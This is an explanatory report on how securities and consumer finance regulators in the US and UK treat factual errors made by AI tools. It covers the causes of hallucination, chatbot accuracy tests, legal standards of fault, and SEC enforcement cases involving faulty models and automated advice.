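# How Securities and Consumer Finance Regulators Treat Factual Errors from AI Tools

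## AI errors, regulators and legal duties

Financial firms use AI tools to answer customers' questions, summarise documents, draft disclosures and help staff who give advice. The tools sometimes make factual errors, meaning false, outdated or materially incomplete statements about a fee, a rule, an account or a company's earnings. Regulators in the United States and the United Kingdom deal with these errors mainly through laws that predate the technology and apply to false statements however a firm produced them. The main US bodies are the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). Their nearest UK counterpart is the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA).

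A quarter of the brokerage firms that FINRA oversees have told it they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). For *It’s still not magic*, a report for a UK banking charity, Patel surveyed 78 senior practitioners and observers of the industry. They ranked misleading outputs and hallucinations second among AI risks, behind cyber threats and privacy breaches.

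A customer might ask a firm's chat assistant what a fund costs and be told 0.05% a year when the fund actually charges 0.50%. On $100,000, the customer would pay about $500 a year instead of $50. If the fund earned 6% a year before fees, the gap would grow to roughly $27,400 over twenty years. Whether anyone has broken the law depends on what kind of firm offered the assistant, what the customer did with the answer, and what the firm's staff knew or checked. Financial regulators deal mostly with the firm that offers the tool (the deployer) rather than the company that built the underlying model (the developer).

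### Why language models state falsehoods

A language model learns from a very large body of text which continuations are plausible. Plausible continuations are usually true, but nothing in the training objective guarantees it. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that where the training text held no answer, the most likely continuation is still fluent and confident. Errors in the training text add to the problem.

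Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, put this mathematically. They compared generating a true statement with an easier job, labelling a given statement valid or invalid, and proved a relation between the two:

rate of generated errors ≳ 2 × rate of labelling errors

Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only by seeing them in its training text. The hallucination rate on such facts after the first stage of training should be at least the share of them that appear exactly once in that text. If a fifth of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthdays. The full inequality subtracts two terms from this minimum, which are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated.

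*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites evidence that language models are more likely to produce false continuations when the correct fact is rare or inconsistently expressed. Fund fees can be both. The fee of a famous index fund appears on thousands of web pages, while the fee of one share class of a small fund may appear in a handful of filings. The "management fee", "gross expense ratio" and "net expense ratio" may also all differ for the same fund. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor of technology and regulation, made a similar point to the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee. She said that for an AI system, "true" means that it has seen something often enough, as Dojan reports in *Gen AI hallucination a 'core problem' with more oversight in finance field*.

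Later training removes many of these errors but leaves an incentive to guess. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right therefore scores 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. If the tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would average minus 0.4 points, and "I don't know" would score higher. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the main tests for this reason. Training on human ratings can also push a model towards agreeable answers, because raters tend to prefer them.

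*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination across all possible inputs, but also cites evidence that models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty. The proof matters less for a fund-fee assistant, because a firm can limit the assistant to a few questions. Kalai and colleagues note that a model which always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. A firm can also use grounding, which means making the model answer from supplied, checked documents such as the fund's current prospectus. Grounded tools still make mistakes, but "all models hallucinate" seems a weak excuse for getting a particular fee wrong.

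### Five kinds of error

With no fee data, the assistant might have invented the false 0.05% by producing a figure typical of cheap index funds. It might instead have repeated a figure that was correct until the fund raised its charge. A tool can also rely on outdated rules, such as last year's limit on pension contributions. Or it might find the right rate but get the arithmetic wrong, telling the customer that 0.50% of $100,000 is $50.

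Omissions are harder to catch because every sentence in the answer may be true. If the manager's own fee is 0.05% and other costs bring the total to 0.50%, an assistant that mentions only the manager's fee misleads the customer without stating a false number. US securities law treats this kind of half-truth differently from silence. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure omissions cannot support a private claim under the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5(b), but omissions that make a statement misleading can.

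An AI assistant can also give a customer a correct figure that doesn't apply to them. Many funds sell a share class with low fees to institutions and one with higher fees to the public. If the assistant quotes the institutional class's 0.05% fee to a customer who can buy only the retail class, it has told that customer the wrong fee. Checking the answer against the prospectus would not expose the mistake, because the figure appears there, so someone has to check it against the customer's account. The SEC's examination priorities for fiscal 2026 touched on a related problem in automated advice. According to the National Law Review, examiners would consider whether investment decisions made with automated tools fit investors' profiles.

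Regulators group errors more broadly than this. FINRA (2025) defines hallucinations as inaccurate or misleading information that a model presents as fact, and includes misread rules and inaccurate client or market data. It mentions outdated training data under "bias". The narrower categories are still useful because the remedies differ. For example, a calculator can fix arithmetic errors but not errors that come from an outdated document.

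### The four regulators

The SEC, the US federal agency for securities markets, oversees what listed companies disclose to investors and regulates investment advisers, funds, brokers and exchanges. The SEC (2026) counts more than 34,000 registrants in its examination programme. It can write rules, inspect registrants' records, sue in federal court and bring cases before its own administrative judges, although since *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) it must go before a jury to win civil penalties for securities fraud. It cannot prosecute crimes and refers those to the Justice Department. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) counts 348 enforcement actions in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, down from 456 and 583 in the two years before. Civil penalties came to $343 million.

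FINRA is a private, non-profit body that regulates US broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. The SEC supervises it and must approve most of its rules. FINRA examines its member firms and can fine, suspend or expel them and their staff. It has no authority over a firm that is only an investment adviser, so its rules may cover a wrong fee at a broker-dealer but not the same error at such an adviser.

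The CFPB covers consumer finance, including mortgages, bank accounts, credit cards, student loans, debt collection and credit reports. It examines banks with more than $10 billion in assets and many non-bank lenders, and it can order refunds and penalties. Its main legal tool is the ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive acts or practices, known as UDAAP. Congress largely excluded firms acting under SEC registration from the bureau's authority, so the fund-fee example would be a CFPB matter only if the product were different, such as a bank's assistant misquoting the monthly charge on a current account. For now the bureau does much less than its powers allow. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, a December 2026 audit by Congress's watchdog, found that the bureau had closed 83% of its ongoing examinations and started one new enforcement case under its new priorities. In earlier years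 it started between 8 and 56. Staff numbers fell by almost 40% between January 2025 and July 2026. The statute remains in force, however, and state attorneys general can enforce much of it.

The FCA combines much of this work in one body. It authorises UK financial firms and polices how they treat customers across banking, insurance, investment and consumer credit. The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, supervises the solvency of banks and insurers. The FCA writes binding rules, fines firms and individuals, requires compensation and can withdraw a firm's permission to do business. A single FCA case could therefore cover a bank that misquotes both a fund fee and an account charge, errors that might go to different agencies in the United States.

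### Which documents bind a firm

Statutes have the most legal force. Congress or Parliament enacts them, and every regulator's power comes from them. Court judgments come next, since judges decide what a statute means, and an appeal court's reading binds the courts below it. A regulator's rule also has the force of law if a statute authorises it, and US courts can strike down a rule that exceeds that authority.

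A settled order, in which a firm accepts a penalty or other terms to end a case, binds only the parties. Other firms study these orders closely because they show how the regulator interprets the law, but usually no judge has tested that interpretation in a contested case. Guidance explains how a regulator reads its own rules. It is not directly binding, so a firm that ignores it takes a risk but does not automatically break the law.

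Examination priorities, a regulator's public list of what its inspectors plan to look at in the coming year, rank lowest. The SEC describes its list as not exhaustive. Hunter (2026), in *Six Takeaways From the SEC's 2027 Exam Priorities*, points out that priorities can still have consequences, because examiners may refer what they find to the enforcement division. Hunter also explains that since a September 2026 executive order, federal agencies have written "super intelligence" where almost everyone else writes "artificial intelligence".

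Much of what US financial regulators have published specifically on generative AI is nonbinding guidance. FINRA states that its annual oversight report, which includes advice on testing and monitoring AI models, creates no new legal requirements. The binding rules are older and more general. FINRA intends its rules to be technologically neutral, and they apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. A firm that followed none of the report's AI practices would not break a rule for that reason alone, but it might have trouble showing that its supervision was reasonable.

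### Material, negligent, fraudulent

Most of the relevant provisions cover only material errors, meaning those important enough to affect the decision of a reasonable investor or consumer. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court asked whether there is a substantial likelihood that a correct statement would have significantly altered the "total mix" of available information. A tenfold error in a fund's fee very probably meets that test, particularly where similar funds compete on differences of a few hundredths of a percent, but misstating a 0.50% fee as 0.49%, a difference of $10 a year on $100,000, very probably does not. The firm might argue that the customer also received a prospectus with the right fee. That argument is stronger if the customer saw the prospectus before buying, and weaker if the firm had encouraged people to ask the assistant instead of reading the prospectus.

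Fault can mean negligence or scienter. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. Scienter is an intent to deceive or, in most US courts, severe recklessness, meaning an extreme departure from ordinary care despite a danger that the person knew about or could hardly have missed. In *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), the Supreme Court held that the SEC must prove scienter under some anti-fraud provisions but not others, even for the same statement.

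The table applies this to the fund-fee answer, assuming that the error is material, that the assistant gave the answer to a customer who then bought the fund, and that the provision covers that type of firm.

| Provision | Fault needed | Firm took reasonable care | Firm was careless | Staff knew the answers were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange Act section 10(b) and Rule 10b-5 | Scienter | No violation | No violation, unless severely reckless | Fraud |
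| Securities Act section 17(a)(2) | Negligence | No violation | Violation | Violation |
| Advisers Act section 206(2) | Negligence | No violation | Violation | Violation |
| FINRA Rule 2210, ban on false statements to the public | None stated | Possible violation | Violation | Violation |

Like FINRA's rule, the CFPB's test for deception does not require proof that anyone meant to mislead. A statement is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead a consumer who interprets it reasonably.

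Scienter is hard to apply when software writes the statement, because software has no intent in the legal sense and perhaps no employee ever read the answer. Courts have had few chances to decide how it applies to language models. The natural approach is to look at what people at the firm knew or had reason to suspect. A fraud claim probably fails if nobody there had reason to suspect a problem, but if managers had received fifty complaints about wrong fees and left the assistant running, a court could find them severely reckless without ruling on the model's intent.

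### False statements about AI

Most publicised enforcement cases with "AI" in the headline concern AI washing rather than errors made by AI tools. In AI washing, a firm makes false claims about its own use of AI, for instance by advertising a stock-picking algorithm that does not exist. Fault is easier to prove in these cases than in the fund-fee example because people wrote the false claims and knew, or could easily have learned, what the software did.

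Regulators often discuss the two problems together. Foley's *SEC Releases Its 2026 Examination Priorities* (2025) reports that SEC examiners would review whether firms' statements about AI were accurate and whether firms had adequate policies for supervising its use. An examiner who tested the supervision might find the wrong fund fee, which a review of the marketing alone would probably miss. *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), by the law firm Debevoise, urges brokers not to overstate their AI in customer communications, citing other regulators' AI washing charges as a reason.

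The SEC's published priorities have since changed, but not to focus on chatbot errors. Hunter cites the law firm MoFo's observation that the 2026 priorities emphasised firms' claims about AI, while those for 2027 put more weight on defences against AI-enabled threats such as deepfakes. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that the agency's enforcement chief is looking for at least two types of fraud: people using AI to deceive social media users, and companies failing to disclose their use of AI properly. Neither type covers an otherwise honest firm whose AI assistant misquotes a fee.

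A single case can still fall into both categories. If the firm advertises that its assistant "always gives the correct fee" while its own test logs show the assistant answering 0.05% for a fund that charges 0.50%, the answer is an AI error and the advertisement is AI washing. Staff who read the logs and kept the advertisement running would struggle to deny scienter.

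## How often AI tools get financial facts wrong

Published error rates for AI answers about money run from a few per cent to more than 90%. Much of the spread comes from differences in what the testers counted as an error. Nearly all the tests used public chatbots such as ChatGPT, not the assistants that banks and brokers offer their customers.

### Saturn's test of 18 models

For *Artificial Authority* (2026), Saturn asked 18 AI models 121 questions about money in the UK, on subjects such as pensions, tax, debt and savings. Saturn put each question to each model five times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question, and collected more than 10,000 responses.

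*AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports that 17 of 18 models averaged 43% accuracy. Saturn excluded the eighteenth because its developer had retired it. Average accuracy was 54% on the easiest questions, which tested general financial literacy and needed no calculation, and 12% on the hard ones, which combined several tax rules with precise figures. The best model, Claude Opus 5 in its reasoning mode, passed 61% of the time overall but only 33% on hard questions. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%.

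An answer passed only if it contained every figure, rule, warning and deadline that Saturn required. This standard is strict, and it gets harder to meet as the number of required items grows. A model that gets each item right 85% of the time, independently of the others, would pass 44% of questions with five required items and 12% of questions with thirteen. Saturn's questions may have had quite different numbers of items, but the example shows that a model can get most items right and still pass only 12% of questions.

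Saturn also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells AI software to financial advisers and serves more than 750 advice firms. Professional Adviser's *Saturn targets £800 advice journey with AI operating system* (2026) reported in July that the company planned to launch a new AI product for those firms in September, the same month Saturn published the test. Its chief executive, Amal Jolly, called at the same time for the FCA to regulate AI, according to Actuarial Post's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time*. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, but Saturn set the pass standard, and a company that sells to advisers benefits when consumers distrust free chatbots.

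### Omissions and invented rules

The 57% failure rate combines very different mistakes. Randall gives the share of failures in each of four categories. Multiplying each share by 57% shows roughly what share of all answers fell into that category, assuming that Saturn put each failed answer in only one.

| Type of failure | Share of failures | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete in some other way | 37.1% | 21.1% |
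| Missing a required figure, limit or deadline | 18.4% | 10.5% |
| Invented rule | 6.1% | 3.5% |
| Outdated rule or guidance | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Everything else | 36.1% | 20.6% |

Omissions therefore made up more than half of the failures, and invented rules appeared in about one answer in 29. The "everything else" row probably includes calculation errors and missed risk warnings, both of which Saturn found. The share of all answers containing a false statement was well below 57%, ranging from about 5% if no answer in that row contained one to about 25% if every answer did.

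A regulator enforcing a ban on false statements should care most about the 3.5% of answers that invented a rule. An invented rule is false even if the rest of the answer is correct, and an assistant giving 100,000 answers a month would invent 3,500 rules at that rate. Outdated rules, at 1.3%, are easier to deal with because a firm can keep its source documents current. Omissions are harder to classify. Some would make an answer a half-truth, while others would not violate a ban on false statements, even though a careful adviser would have included the missing information. The 57% figure is more useful for judging whether a chatbot can replace an adviser than for estimating how often its answers break the law.

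The score on hard questions is more useful in practice, because a firm whose assistant fails most multi-part tax questions can send those to its staff and keep the assistant for simpler ones. The gap between free and paid models matters more to a consumer protection authority, since people who can't afford an adviser are more likely to use the free version.

Claude Haiku 4.5, the worst performer with an 82% failure rate, made a pension tax mistake that could have left a saver with a £17,500 tax charge, according to Actuarial Post. Claude also invented a rule that let a graduate stop student loan repayments after moving abroad. A Gemini model told a borrower that a mortgage payment holiday would not affect their credit score, when it could. Other failures were closer to bad advice than to factual error. Models recommended paying off the highest-interest debts before rent and council tax, which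 could expose someone in arrears to eviction.

### The FCA's pilots

The FCA had tested language models on financial guidance more than a year earlier. *Money Talks* (Ahmed, Almond and colleagues, 2025) describes two pilots that FCA staff ran. The paper presents the work as research and states that it sets no expectations for firms.

In the first pilot, 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote simple definitions of 241 finance and economics terms, with examples. The researchers tried three styles of prompt on each model. Two FCA employees rated the output from each combination of model and prompt on scales from 1 to 5, using human-written definitions for comparison. Overall, more than 90% of responses scored 4 or 5.

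The markers scored accuracy and misinformation separately, to distinguish definitions that left out something important from those that contained something false. Ahmed and colleagues report in the annexes to the research note that when GPT-4 received detailed instructions but no sample definitions, its definitions scored 4 or 5 for accuracy in 82% of ratings and for absence of misinformation in 96%. As in Saturn's test, omissions were more common than false statements. Both figures were above 92% for the other five combinations of model and prompt. One model defined "contracting in", a pensions term, without mentioning pensions. The researchers had also asked the models to write as if for an eight-year-old, which caused other errors, such as a suggestion that money from a debit card is magic.

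These scores do not show that models got worse between 2023 and 2026. Defining an annuity is easier than applying pension tax rules to a particular saver, and an answer marked 4 out of 5 could have a small gap for which Saturn would have failed it.

In the second pilot, the FCA recruited 9,305 UK adults and randomly assigned them to three groups of about 3,100. Each participant had to choose among four savings accounts for someone who could save £200 a month, would not need the money for a year and wanted the best interest rate. The right choice was a regular saver account.

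- The first group read a page of questions and answers written by people, and 49% chose correctly.
- The second group had the same page and could also open a chatbot. Their result was one percentage point lower, which is not a statistically significant difference.
- The third group had only the chatbot, and their result was 12 points lower, at about 37%.

False statements probably didn't cause the 12-point drop. The chatbot was a simulation that gave prepared answers to three set questions. A language model wrote the text, but the researchers reviewed it for accuracy and picked the best versions. Part of the drop came from the roughly one-quarter of the third group who never opened the chatbot and so saw no guidance. But people who clicked on at least one follow-up question still chose correctly only 40% of the time. Ahmed and colleagues suspect that the layout, with larger blocks of text,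 made the information harder to use. They tested only one product, and they changed the wording and layout together, so they can't separate the two effects.

The FCA says its approach to AI focuses on outcomes for consumers. A firm that checked only whether each sentence was true would have missed this problem, and participants would not have reported it. Those offered a chatbot were more likely than the others to say they would use one for financial decisions in future.

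### Other tests of chatbots

Consumer groups and companies have run smaller tests with more lenient marking. In September 2025, the UK consumer group Which? asked six AI tools 40 common questions about money, law, health and consumer rights. The news site DIGIT reports that Perplexity came first with 71% overall and 72% for accuracy, while ChatGPT scored 64% and Meta AI 55%. These scores don't measure the share of answers that were right. In a test of five free tools on 15 personal finance questions, Which? awarded up to 20 points each for accuracy, honesty, relevance, clarity and ethical responsibility. Under that scheme, an answer that states the main rule correctly but omits a deadline could keep most of its points, whereas Saturn would fail it if the deadline was on its list.

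AI tools with high average scores can still make serious errors. Raconteur's *Investors warned over inaccurate AI guidance* describes a test by the company PsyFi Money in which Claude ranked second, behind ChatGPT, which scored 82 out of 100. Asked for the safest way for a beginner to buy cryptocurrency, Claude said the exchange Binance was registered with the FCA, but the FCA had ordered Binance to stop regulated activities in the UK in 2021. Researchers at the ODI, a UK institute that studies data and its uses, saw a similar pattern in chatbots' answers about government services and taxes. Most answers were accurate, but every model gave some that were badly wrong.

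Little academic work has examined false financial facts from AI tools. Al-Sibai's *Top Chatbots Are Giving Horrible Financial Advice* describes a 2025 test in which Gary Smith, Valentina Liberman and Isaac Warshaw put 12 finance questions to ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-V2, Grok 3 Beta and Gemini 2. Their publisher, Mind Matters, gives the conclusion in the title of its own article, *LLMs Still Cannot be Trusted for Financial Advice* (2025). Twelve questions are too few to estimate an error rate, and developers have since replaced all four models.

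Two more recent studies examine the quality of AI financial advice. MIT Sloan describes research in which 1,000 adults wrote their own prompts asking GPT-5.2, GPT-5.6 or Gemini for advice on spending and investing. The researchers compared the advice with an economic model of good decisions over a lifetime. The chatbots sensibly recommended saving during working years and holding diversified funds, but adjusted poorly to shocks such as unemployment. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) reports that most models recommended safer portfolios than professional advisers did, which could cost an investor up to £42,000 per £100,000 over 20 years. A chatbot can recommend an overly cautious portfolio without saying anything false, so neither study is much help in measuring factual errors.

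The evidence is weaker still for questions about listed companies. Ftrain's *The Future University* reproduces the abstract of a study that put more than 95 equity research questions to GPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Claude and a specialist system called SuperInvesting. The specialist system did best, averaging 8.96 out of 10 for factual accuracy, and had the lowest hallucination rate. The average score doesn't show how many answers contained a wrong number, which a company would need to know before using such a tool on its earnings release.

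### Newer models and grounding

Newer models seem to make fewer errors. 金融界's *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026), a Chinese portal's summary of Financial Times coverage, reports that newer models in Saturn's test generally beat older ones, though the best still failed 39% of the time. The FCA's first pilot found no significant difference in accuracy between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, perhaps because writing definitions was easy for both.

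The evidence on grounding is less direct. In the equity research study, Perplexity, which looks up live information, did well on questions that needed recent data. In a benchmark by the US company EdWealth, the accuracy scores of its AI finance coach, Ed, often matched those of ChatGPT and Gemini, even though Ed can draw on more than 120 tools that look up company filings, live prices and similar data. Ed scored higher for usefulness, averaging 4.24 out of 5 in July 2026, against 3.62 for ChatGPT and 3.47 for Gemini. EdWealth designed the benchmark and sells Ed, so the accuracy result is more credible than the usefulness result.

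Neither comparison isolates the effect of grounding, because the systems differ in other ways. A cleaner experiment would give one model the same questions with and without a firm's documents. Instructions also affect accuracy. When the ODI's researchers forced models to answer more briefly, factual accuracy fell, which could be a problem for a bank that wants short replies in a small chat window.

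### Surveys of losses and escaped errors

Surveys cover harm, which the tests can't measure, but most rely on what people remember or suspect. PBS News' *When managing your money, take a chatbot's 'confidence' with a grain of* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 2,000 US adults in which 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. That would be roughly 50 million people across the whole adult population, which seems too high. Pearl.com, which commissioned the survey, is a professional services platform, so it competes with chatbots. EdWealth cites an Intuit Credit Karma survey in which 52% of adults who had acted on AI financial advice reported a poor decision. Neither figure separates false facts from bad luck. Someone who bought a fund just before the market fell may blame the chatbot even if everything it told them was true.

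In a survey by Macabacus, which makes software for finance teams, 62% of financial services professionals said they believed an AI error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year (Randall, 2026, *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error*). The title of Macabacus's press release, *62% of financial services professionals say an AI-generated error has reached a client* (2026), omits the internal decision-makers, which makes the finding sound worse than it was.

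Many of the 62% were guessing, having chosen the answer "probably, but no one noticed". Randall gives their share as 46% of the 62%, which would leave about 33% of all respondents with a firmer basis for their belief. But the 38% who were confident that no error had escaped are a share of all respondents, and if the 46% is too, only 16% had that firmer basis. Macabacus surveyed its own users, and it sells to the kind of firm that would buy better checks.

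*84% of execs trust AI is accurate* (Gaetano, 2026) reports that 26% of surveyed executives said internal audits had found AI errors that reached the board or people outside the company. Audit findings are better evidence than suspicions, but the 26% isn't an error rate, because it doesn't reflect how many errors each company's auditors found.

### Why there is no figure for licensed firms' own tools

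No published study appears to give an error rate for AI tools as licensed firms deploy them. Saturn and Which? tested products anyone can open in a browser. A broker's assistant may run on the same model, but the broker chooses its documents, limits its topics, connects it to account records and perhaps has staff check some of the answers. These changes could make it much more accurate than the public version. They could also add errors that a public chatbot can't make, such as taking the wrong share class's fee from the right prospectus. A firm with millions of customers may also prefer a cheaper model, which can be less accurate.

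The error rate also depends on the mix of questions. With Saturn's average scores, a tool that received nine easy questions for every hard one would fail about 50% of the time, and the same tool would fail 67% of the time if it received equal numbers of each. An error rate measured among one firm's customers would therefore not apply to another firm whose customers ask a different mix of questions.

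Outsiders would struggle to measure how often a firm's AI tool gets facts wrong. They would need accounts at the firm, and the right answer to "what will I pay?" depends on records that only the customer and the firm can see. The firm has those records and its own transcripts, so its staff could check a random sample of answers large enough to put a reliable upper limit on the error rate. The firm has little reason to publish the result, because claimants and competitors could quote it. Examiners can ask for such records, but they don't normally publish what they find at individual firms.

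## Errors in investment advice

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 is the main federal law for firms that charge clients for advice about securities. An adviser whose AI tool misinforms a client can violate the Act, often without anyone intending to deceive, even though the Act doesn't mention software. Suppose the assistant that quoted a 0.05% fee for a fund that charges 0.50% belongs to an SEC-registered adviser, and the client who asked about the fee then puts $100,000 into the fund.

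### How a wrong fee becomes a violation

An investment adviser is a fiduciary, so it must not put its own interests ahead of its clients'. In a 2019 interpretation, the SEC divided this obligation into a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. Under the duty of care, an adviser must give advice in the client's best interest and investigate an investment well enough to avoid relying on materially inaccurate or incomplete information. The SEC added that these duties apply to automated advisers. If an AI assistant recommended a fund partly because it seemed cheap, and nobody had arranged for the assistant to look up the actual fee, the adviser probably breached its duty of care.

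The duty of loyalty concerns conflicts of interest, so a random mistake doesn't breach it. But suppose an adviser earns more when clients buy a particular fund. When its AI tool overstates the fund's fee, staff correct the answer within a day, but they leave understatements uncorrected for months. Although each error began innocently, the pattern of corrections favours the firm at its clients' expense.

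A breach of either duty can violate section 206(2) of the Act, which bans any practice that "operates as a fraud or deceit" on a client or prospective client. *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963) involved a firm that published a newsletter with about 5,000 subscribers. The firm bought shares, recommended them to readers and sold when the price rose, without telling anyone. Lower courts refused the SEC an injunction because it had not shown that the firm meant to harm its readers or that they had lost money. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that section 206 did not require the SEC to prove either. Later courts concluded that negligence is enough under section 206(2), while section 206(1), which covers schemes to defraud, requires scienter.

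In *Robare Group v. SEC* (2019), a Texas adviser received payments from the brokerage Fidelity when its clients held certain funds, and did not properly disclose the conflict. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the finding of negligence under section 206(2), although the firm had used outside compliance consultants. It threw out a second finding, that the firm had willfully omitted facts from an SEC filing, because carelessness does not amount to willfulness. An adviser who defends an AI tool's error by saying the supplier vouched for its accuracy would be making much the same argument as Robare made about its consultants.

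Negligence in the fund-fee case depends on whether a reasonably careful adviser would have prevented the error. The correct fee is in the prospectus, and software can look it up for almost nothing. If 200 clients each invested $100,000 after getting the wrong answer, together they would pay about $90,000 more in the first year than they expected. Skipping the check therefore looks careless. The adviser has a better defence if it tested the assistant thoroughly, found no problem, and promptly corrected an isolated error that occurred later.

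Since November 2022, investment advisers' advertisements have had to comply with the SEC's Marketing Rule, which bans untrue statements of material fact. It also bans material statements of fact unless the adviser has a reasonable basis for believing it can substantiate them if the SEC asks. The false 0.05% figure violates both bans. The second ban matters more when a claim is hard to check. For example, an assistant might show a visitor the claim that the fund had "beaten most of its rivals over ten years". That might be true, but the adviser would need performance data to support it, because a language model's output would not be a reasonable basis.

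However, the rule mainly covers communications to more than one person that offer advisory services to prospective clients, or new services to existing ones, so many chats are not advertisements. A single answer to a client about a fund they already own would normally fall outside the rule. When the SEC adopted it, the agency said that algorithm-based messages nominally addressed to one person could still count as advertisements if a firm distributed them widely. A public website's assistant that promotes the adviser's services and gives everyone the same wrong fee seems close to that, though the SEC adopted the rule before such assistants were common.

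Finally, the compliance rule requires advisers to adopt and implement written policies reasonably designed to prevent violations, and to review them every year. If an adviser's manual says that an employee will check fifty of its AI assistant's answers against prospectuses each week, and nobody has done so since March, the SEC could bring a case under this rule without showing that any client received a false answer. Hoyle (2026), who works for the compliance technology company MirrorWeb, warns advisers that policies that exist mainly on paper offer no protection in an examination.

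### The enforcement record

The SEC has applied these provisions to faulty investment models, automated services and figures from outside suppliers. The table lists the main cases, then two about AI washing. Nearly all the firms settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, though F-Squared admitted wrongdoing.

| Case | Main Advisers Act provisions | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| AXA Rosenberg (2011) | Section 206 fraud provisions, compliance rule | $217 million to clients and a $25 million penalty |
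| Aegon and Transamerica advisers (2018) | Section 206(2), compliance rule | $97.6 million, including a $36.3 million penalty |
| Two Sigma (2025) | Section 206(2), compliance rule, failure to supervise | $90 million in penalties, besides $165 million repaid to clients |
| Wealthfront (2018) | Section 206(2), advertising and compliance rules | $250,000 |
| Betterment (2023) | Section 206(2), compliance rule | $9 million |
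| F-Squared (2014) | Section 206 fraud provisions, advertising rule | $35 million |
| Thirteen advisers that repeated F-Squared's figures (2016) | Advertising and record-keeping rules | $100,000 to $500,000 each |
| Delphia (2024) | Section 206(2), Marketing Rule, compliance rule | $225,000 |
| Global Predictions (2024) | Section 206(2), Marketing Rule, compliance rule | $175,000 |

### Faulty models

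AXA Rosenberg invested clients' money using a quantitative model. In 2007, a coding error disabled one of the components that managed risk. An employee discovered the error in June 2009, but a senior official told colleagues to keep quiet about it. The firm blamed market volatility for poor returns and did not inform clients of the error until April 2010. Barr Rosenberg, a co-founder, later paid $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the securities industry.

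An inexperienced junior analyst at Aegon's US investment adviser built the models behind several mutual funds and other strategies, and the models contained many errors. The SEC found that the firms had promoted the strategies without first confirming that the models worked as intended. When the firms discovered errors, they stopped using the models but didn't tell investors why.

Two Sigma, a hedge fund manager, knew by March 2019 that some employees could change live investment models without approval. It did not fix the problem until August 2023. By then one employee had altered more than a dozen models, leaving some client funds about $165 million worse off. The penalties against the firm also covered a separate violation involving whistleblower protections, so the total doesn't show how much it was penalized for the model failures alone.

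In each of these cases, the SEC objected to the firm's conduct as well as the error, because the firm had failed to test a model, left a known weakness in place or hidden a mistake from clients. An adviser who buys a language model can't inspect it the way Aegon could have inspected its analyst's work, but can still test its answers. The adviser also controls the instructions and documents that the model uses. If any employee can edit the model's table of fund fees without approval, the adviser has a weakness much like Two Sigma's.

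The amounts AXA Rosenberg and Two Sigma paid are a poor guide to what a misquoted fee would cost. Their models managed whole portfolios, so one error could affect every client at once. An assistant that misquotes one fund's fee to 200 people does far less damage. But AXA Rosenberg's worst mistake was keeping quiet about an error it had discovered, and an adviser could do the same with a misquoted fee.

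### Automated services that did not work as described

Wealthfront and Betterment are "robo-advisers", which manage portfolios largely with software. Both offered tax-loss harvesting, the practice of selling investments at a loss to reduce a client's tax bill. US tax law disallows the loss if the client buys substantially the same investment within 30 days before or after the sale, which is known as a wash sale. Wealthfront told clients that it monitored their accounts for trades that might trigger wash sales. It did not, and wash sales occurred in at least 31% of the accounts enrolled in the service.

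Betterment changed its software to scan some accounts every other day instead of daily, without telling clients. Two coding errors also stopped the software from harvesting tax losses for thousands of clients. More than 25,000 accounts lost about $4 million in potential tax benefits, an average of roughly $160 each. The $9 million penalty was more than twice the clients' total loss.

These cases are a warning to advisers who describe their AI tools precisely and then change them. The statement "Our assistant quotes fees from the current prospectus" may be true at launch but becomes false if the adviser stops updating the documents or moves to a cheaper model that often ignores the prospectus. The marketing department may never hear about a change that the technology department considers minor.

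A vaguer promise is safer, but a disclaimer can also mislead clients. An adviser might write that the assistant "may make mistakes" and that clients waive any claim arising from its answers. The warning is honest, but the waiver is a hedge clause, a contract term that limits an adviser's liability. The SEC treats such clauses as misleading when they lead clients to believe they have given up rights they still have. The agency still takes action over such clauses. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for October 2026* (2026) includes an adviser's settlement over misleading hedge clauses.

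### False figures from a supplier

F-Squared sold AlphaSector, a strategy for moving money among exchange-traded funds, and advertised its returns from 2001 to 2008 as real when they were hypothetical. The calculation also applied trading signals a week before anyone could have acted on them, which inflated the results by about 350%.

Thirteen other advisers repeated F-Squared's false performance record in their own marketing. The SEC found that they had negligently relied on F-Squared's claims without obtaining enough documentation to support them, but it did not accuse them of knowing that the claims were false. Andrew Ceresney, then the SEC's enforcement director, said that an adviser who repeats another firm's performance claims must verify them first. The fund manager Virtus had paid $16.5 million the year before for using the same record.

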